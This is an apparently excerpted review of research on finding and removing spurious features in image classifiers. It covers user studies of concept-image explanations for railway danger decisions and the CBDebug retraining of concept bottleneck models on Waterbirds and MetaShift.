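*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to write down the suspected bias, so the auditor doesn't need to think of a word. The program searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures the classifier assigns strongly to one class. It generates 50 such pictures, captions them, and uses a language model to turn the captions into a report. It needs the classifier but none of the classifier's training data.

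The researchers tested the reports on classifiers they had trained to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One version of the training data had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one, while the other was balanced. In the user study, 100 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk first compared DEXTER's images with those of an earlier method, then rated the bias reports for accuracy, clarity and interpretability.

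The reports received an average of 4.01 out of 5. Those on the biased classifier scored 4.20 and 4.10 for its two classes, and those on the balanced one scored 3.89 and 3.88. But the researchers had told participants about the biases in the data beforehand, so participants could compare a report with the known answer rather than discover the bias themselves. In a stricter test, participants would see reports on both classifiers without this information and have to say which one was biased and how.

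Carnemolla and colleagues also compared DEXTER's reports with reports written from the training images. The similarity scores were 0.92 and 0.91 for the biased classifier, and 0.85 and 0.91 for the balanced one. These scores hardly distinguish the two classifiers, perhaps because reports on the same subject share much of their wording. Another check gave more direct evidence. When the researchers added a report's most prominent cue to the image prompt, the new pictures activated the classifier more strongly, as expected if the classifier relies on that cue.

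### Spurious links that a program proposes

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, automate the search for spurious links between a model's internal features and its classes. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, to approximate part of a vision transformer's computation. The transcoder's weights indicate how strongly each feature feeds into features in later layers. Their program then looks for features that are strongly linked to a class but rarely active on images of that class, and treats those links as probably spurious.

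For an ImageNet classifier, the program proposed graffiti as a feature for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Earlier research had also found both. An auditor might not have thought of either. But a person still has to look at example images to decide that a feature means "graffiti", and could instead conclude from nine photographs of painted freight cars that it means bright colours or lettering.

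Some of the rule's candidates may be false alarms because, as Chen, Li and Peng note, features that are rarely active together can have large weights between them without any meaningful connection. The rule could also miss common shortcuts. If most photographs of dogs show a lawn and the classifier relies on it, the lawn has a strong link and is often active, so the program would classify it as a genuine cause rather than a spurious feature.

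The researchers also tried to remove a known bias, using Waterbirds, a dataset that usually shows water birds on water and land birds on land. Switching off the features they associated with the backgrounds raised accuracy on water birds on land from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy on water birds on land to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. However, the method had compared images with water and land backgrounds, so someone had already identified the background as a likely source of bias. This result is good evidence that the program can remove a known bias, but it doesn't test whether a user would have found the bias.

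### From planted to natural biases

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on Two4Two would probably also do badly on natural images whose important features overlap. This seems right for the concepts, since photographs have many more overlapping properties than the block animals do. Success on Two4Two is harder to generalize, because the people who found the colour bias had only five properties to consider, and the images varied only in ways the researchers had chosen.

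Planted biases also tend to be easier to find because experimenters want to be sure that the model uses them. Adebayo and colleagues' biased models changed their answer in more than 85% of the relevant cases. Many natural biases are probably closer in strength to Casper and colleagues' ordinary objects, which worked in less than half of cases, or to Two4Two's colour, which flipped only 7% of predictions. A natural bias may also depend on a combination of properties that has no everyday name.

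But people bring knowledge to real images that they couldn't have about Peekies and Stretchies. A radiologist may suspect a hospital tag immediately. The same knowledge can mislead the radiologist into focusing on anatomy when the model is responding to the scanner. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model trained to detect hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

Users have found biases that nobody planted, without special explanations. Sixt and colleagues mention that Twitter users discovered from cropped images that the site's automatic cropping favoured white people over people of colour. These users had many outputs to compare and could try new pictures, much as SMILY's users could search again with a cropped image. Most studies of planted biases show participants a fixed set of images, so these studies may underestimate what people can find by running their own tests.

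## Railway danger images: whether people object to an irrelevant feature

An auditor who discovers what a classifier relies on still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Sixt and colleagues' pilot participants sometimes approved a classifier they knew to be biased. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, studied this judgement with a simulated AI system that labelled photographs of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. The researchers set the system's decisions themselves and chose the images that explained them.

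### How to read concept images

The explanation for each decision was five *concept images*, other photographs from the dataset that supposedly activated the model similarly. A viewer has to compare them with the original. For example, if the person is equally close to the tracks in all five, the model used closeness, and if the person is walking in some and sitting in others, it ignored the action.

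With a real model, this reasoning can fail in two ways. A common property can repeat by chance. If the model ignores a property that a share q of the dataset has, five images chosen for other reasons will all have it with probability q⁵. That is 0.0003 for a property found in a fifth of the images, but 0.59 for one found in nine tenths. A property can also repeat because it accompanies something the model uses. If people at one site always stand close to the tracks, a model that uses only distance from the tracks may keep returning pictures of that site. In the experiment, participants were supposed to assume that the model had used any background that repeated.

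### Four properties, the same or varied

The concept images could match the original in four properties:

- the person's distance from the tracks (less or more than one metre)
- the direction the person was facing, towards the tracks or away from them
- the person's action, such as walking or sitting
- the background

The first three properties were relevant to danger, but the background was not, because all the photographs came from one railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially. For each property, either all five concept images matched the original ("same") or only two or three did ("varied").

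The 59 participants came from a university's volunteer pool and each completed 128 trials. They first watched a video that explained concept images using the example of recognising a dog, and warned that too much similarity calls into question whether the AI would be robust enough to recognise other images. In each trial, they said whether the AI's decision was correct, then saw the concept images and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

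Someone who applied the warning would give higher ratings when the background varied. The mean ratings were:

| Property | Same | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The differences for distance, direction and action were statistically significant, but the difference for background was not (p = 0.10). The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 3.1 points for background, so the true average could be zero or a small preference for repetition. The warning should have encouraged a preference for variation, but the interval includes only a very slight one.

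An average near zero could also come from two groups with opposite preferences. Müller and Klausing checked for this and found that for 40 people, ratings for same and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points. Another 14 preferred the same background, and 5 preferred variation. Some of these 19 may have shown a difference of five points or more by chance. If a person's ratings scatter by 25 points from trial to trial, someone with no preference would show a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

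Participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, but only when the distance varied. Müller and Klausing relate this to two flaws, overfitting and shortcut learning. An overfitted model uses irrelevant properties in addition to relevant ones, while a model that has learned a shortcut uses irrelevant ones instead. They conclude that participants seemed indifferent to overfitting and even rewarded shortcut learning.

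The evidence that people reward shortcuts is weak. The preference for a repeated background was significant in only two of the eight combinations of the other three properties, and both of those included a repeated action. There was no significant preference when only the background was repeated, which is the clearest case of a shortcut. The analysis also tested many interactions, and the three reported for background had p-values between 0.014 and 0.046, so a stricter threshold could have excluded them. A much safer conclusion is that participants did not lower their ratings for a repeated background.

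### Generalisations and mistakes

The study followed up on a railway experiment by Müller (2025), reported in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*. It had 33 participants and 60 trials, and also used a simulated AI. Each decision came with five image snippets, which matched the original in one of five ways. The examples in the table are for a photograph of a person walking on the tracks.

| Type of concept | What the snippets showed | Mean rating |
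|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, on the tracks or elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People wearing blue jeans, for example | 31.9 |

Müller had expected people to rate generalisations as highly as precise matches and higher than wrong actions. A model that responds to anyone on the tracks, whatever they are doing, may cope better with new situations. But participants rated generalisations lower than precise matches and about the same as a consistent mistake. This doesn't prove that they undervalued robustness, since what a person is doing can affect the danger. Müller and Klausing raised this objection, so they added the background, which clearly should not matter.

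Participants in the earlier study also named each concept and explained their ratings. They often complained that a concept was not precise enough, but never that one was too precise. For the irrelevant concepts, only 42% of the names mentioned a surface property such as clothing, and some people wrote only "person" or "man". The names had to be short, so someone who left out the jeans may still have noticed them. The irrelevant concepts received the lowest ratings, but they also left out the person's relation to the tracks, and people may have objected to that omission more than to the irrelevant clothing. The explanations don't show which mattered more, since only 4.0% of them mentioned irrelevance and 2.4% mentioned missing tracks. An objection to the omission would also explain the later result, because a repeated background doesn't remove the person or the tracks from the picture.

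Müller suggested that people might judge generalisations differently if they learned about overfitting and robustness. The warning in the later study was an attempt to teach this, but every participant received it, so the study can't show whether it had any effect.

### Why a repeated background did not lower the ratings

Participants may have overlooked the repetition, since they had to infer it by comparing six pictures while also keeping track of distance, direction and action. The later study included no question about what they had noticed. But if the preference for repeated backgrounds at varied distances is real, at least some of them must have noticed the repetition.

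Others may have noticed the repeated background and not minded it. Müller and Klausing suggest that when the AI got distance and direction wrong, people wanted it to get at least something right. People may also have applied a habit from human conversation, where someone pointing out a difference often keeps everything else constant. A constant background could then seem like part of a good explanation. Because all the photographs came from one facility, participants could also reasonably have taken the background as a sign of the location.

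The best-supported explanation is that participants rated how well the AI had done its job, as the question asked, rather than what the model relied on. A large part of that job was making the right decision, and whether participants agreed with the decision could matter more than whether the concepts in the explanation were relevant. In the earlier study, when the AI said "dangerous" and participants agreed, they gave it 44.3 points on average even with irrelevant concepts. When they disagreed with the same decision, they gave it only 40.7 even with precise concepts.

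Müller and Klausing propose a more specific version of this, called substitution, in which people replace a difficult question with an easier one. Instead of asking which properties the model had used, participants may have asked which properties matter for danger and ignored the background, which doesn't. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) provides a precedent, using the same rating question. Its participants knew that the simulated system could only detect people, not judge danger, but they still rated it lower for missing people who were in danger.

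In an audit, someone who overlooked the background needs a clearer display, while someone who noticed it but thought it harmless needs to learn why it matters. A participant who rated only the decision may need neither, because a high rating for a correct decision is a fair answer to the question. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by asking participants directly whether the AI had used the background and whether it should have.

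The result also may not apply to railway professionals. *Beyond object identification* studied the cues train drivers use to judge collision risk, on the assumption that drivers interpret a scene to anticipate how it will develop. Müller and Klausing note that drivers can learn a lot about danger from the surroundings, so they might pay more attention to the background and have better reasons to accept it. Real concept images would make the task harder for anyone. For example, a model that relied on sunny weather might return images of five different places with only the sunshine in common.

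### Asking users to remove concepts

Nobody asked the railway participants to look for irrelevant properties. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked users to do this, then changed the models according to their answers.

A *concept bottleneck model* classifies an image in two steps. It first gives the image a score for each of a set of concepts, then computes the label from those scores alone:

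y = h(φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the list of concept scores for image x, and h is usually a weighted sum for each class. A user can remove a concept by setting its weights to zero.

Enouen and Galhotra tested two such models. In the first, Post-hoc CBM, each concept is a word or phrase. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to build one on top of an existing network such as CLIP. The score of concept i is

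s_i = f(x) · c_i / |c_i|²

where f(x) is the image's embedding and c_i is the embedding of the concept's name. Suppose an image scores 0.3 for "beach" and 0.2 for "hooked beak", and the class "waterbird" gives them weights of 2 and 1. The total for "waterbird" is 0.8, and removing "beach" leaves 0.2.

The second was PIP-Net, whose concepts are prototypes shown as image patches. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains that these prototypes compete for each location in the image. Like ProtoPNet, PIP-Net adds up each prototype's strongest match, but its weights are never negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) says users often find prototypes with no clear meaning.

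Six computer science graduate students inspected both models on two tasks. The first was telling waterbirds from landbirds in the Waterbirds photographs, where the background usually matches the bird. The second was telling cats from dogs in MetaShift, where the animal correlates with an indoor or outdoor setting. The instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow. For PIP-Net, the students saw ten patches for each prototype and marked prototypes that did not focus on the right object. For Post-hoc CBM, they read a list of concept names and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the class or not a cause of it.

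### How consistently users chose

Enouen and Galhotra had two students inspect each trained model and measured how often the students' choices agreed. For PIP-Net, agreement was 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. For the text-based model, it was 51.4% and 44.8%.

The high agreement figures could partly reflect chance, depending on how agreement is calculated. PIP-Net learned about 100 to 200 prototypes. If two people each marked 5 of 150 at random, they would agree on about 94% of them, because both would leave most unmarked. The text-based model had only about 10 to 30 concepts. Two people who each marked half of these at random would agree on about 50%, which is close to the students' rate.

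People agreed less about words than about pictures, even though they had to work out what the pictures meant, but the two tasks required different judgements. A student looking at patches only had to see whether they showed the animal or its surroundings, while a student reading words had to decide whether a property could help define the class. A phrase like "green primary color" could refer to a bird or to leaves.

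GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, also did the text task without seeing any images. The researchers gave it the concept names and a description of the classification task, and asked which concepts were spurious. It marked more of them than the students did on average, and its choices led to similar results after the full retraining procedure. Marking "beach" as irrelevant to birds therefore requires knowledge about birds, but no understanding of how the vision model uses the concept. The vision model's design already separated the background into named concepts, which would otherwise have been most of the auditor's work.

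Unlike most of the railway participants, the students objected to irrelevant properties. They had been told to look for them, but the studies also differed in other ways. The students had technical training, and PIP-Net could show a background as a separate patch. In the railway images, the background surrounded a person in every picture, and participants could tell that the model used it only by noticing that it recurred across the pictures.

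### What removal and retraining changed

Enouen and Galhotra judged the edited models mainly by *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the combination of class and setting it handles worst. Waterbirds on land are a rare combination, appearing in 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Version | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
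|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Marked concepts removed | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removing the marked concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made the text-based model much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this model, with so few concepts, had learned to rely on the background and made little use of the birds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported significant gains from users' edits without retraining, so the effect of removal seems to depend heavily on which concepts remain.

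Ordinary retraining used the same biased photographs, and the background became important again through different concepts. The text-based model's five most important concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree" before the edit and "bamboo" after it. A user who had correctly removed every background concept on the original list would have had to inspect the model again to notice the change.

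The researchers' own method, CBDebug, uses the marked concepts to change the training data. It first records how strongly each training image activates them. It then shuffles the class labels, which breaks any link between label and background, and trains a small classifier to tell shuffled pairs of label and activations from real ones. If the classifier gives an image's pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image receives the weight

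u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on land is so unusual that its pair looks shuffled. If the probability that a pair is shuffled is 0.875, for example, its weight is 7. With the concepts one student marked, waterbirds on land had an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water 0.6. Given the number of images in each group, waterbirds on land would need a weight of about 15 to remove the correlation completely, so the marked concepts probably captured only part of the background. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into images that follow the usual pattern, such as adding bamboo to a waterbird on water.

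CBDebug had the highest worst-group accuracy of the four versions in every column. The size of its gain is uncertain for the text-based model on Waterbirds, where results varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Even with CBDebug, that model misclassified about half of the worst group.

A concept's name also doesn't guarantee what its score contains. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, describe information leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about other concepts or about things missing from the concept list. Leakage gets worse when a model uses many concepts, and they cite a Post-hoc CBM that used about 50 for each of ten classes. If the score for "green primary color" rises with the amount of foliage in a photograph, a model still uses some information about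 forest after a user removes "forest" and keeps the colour.
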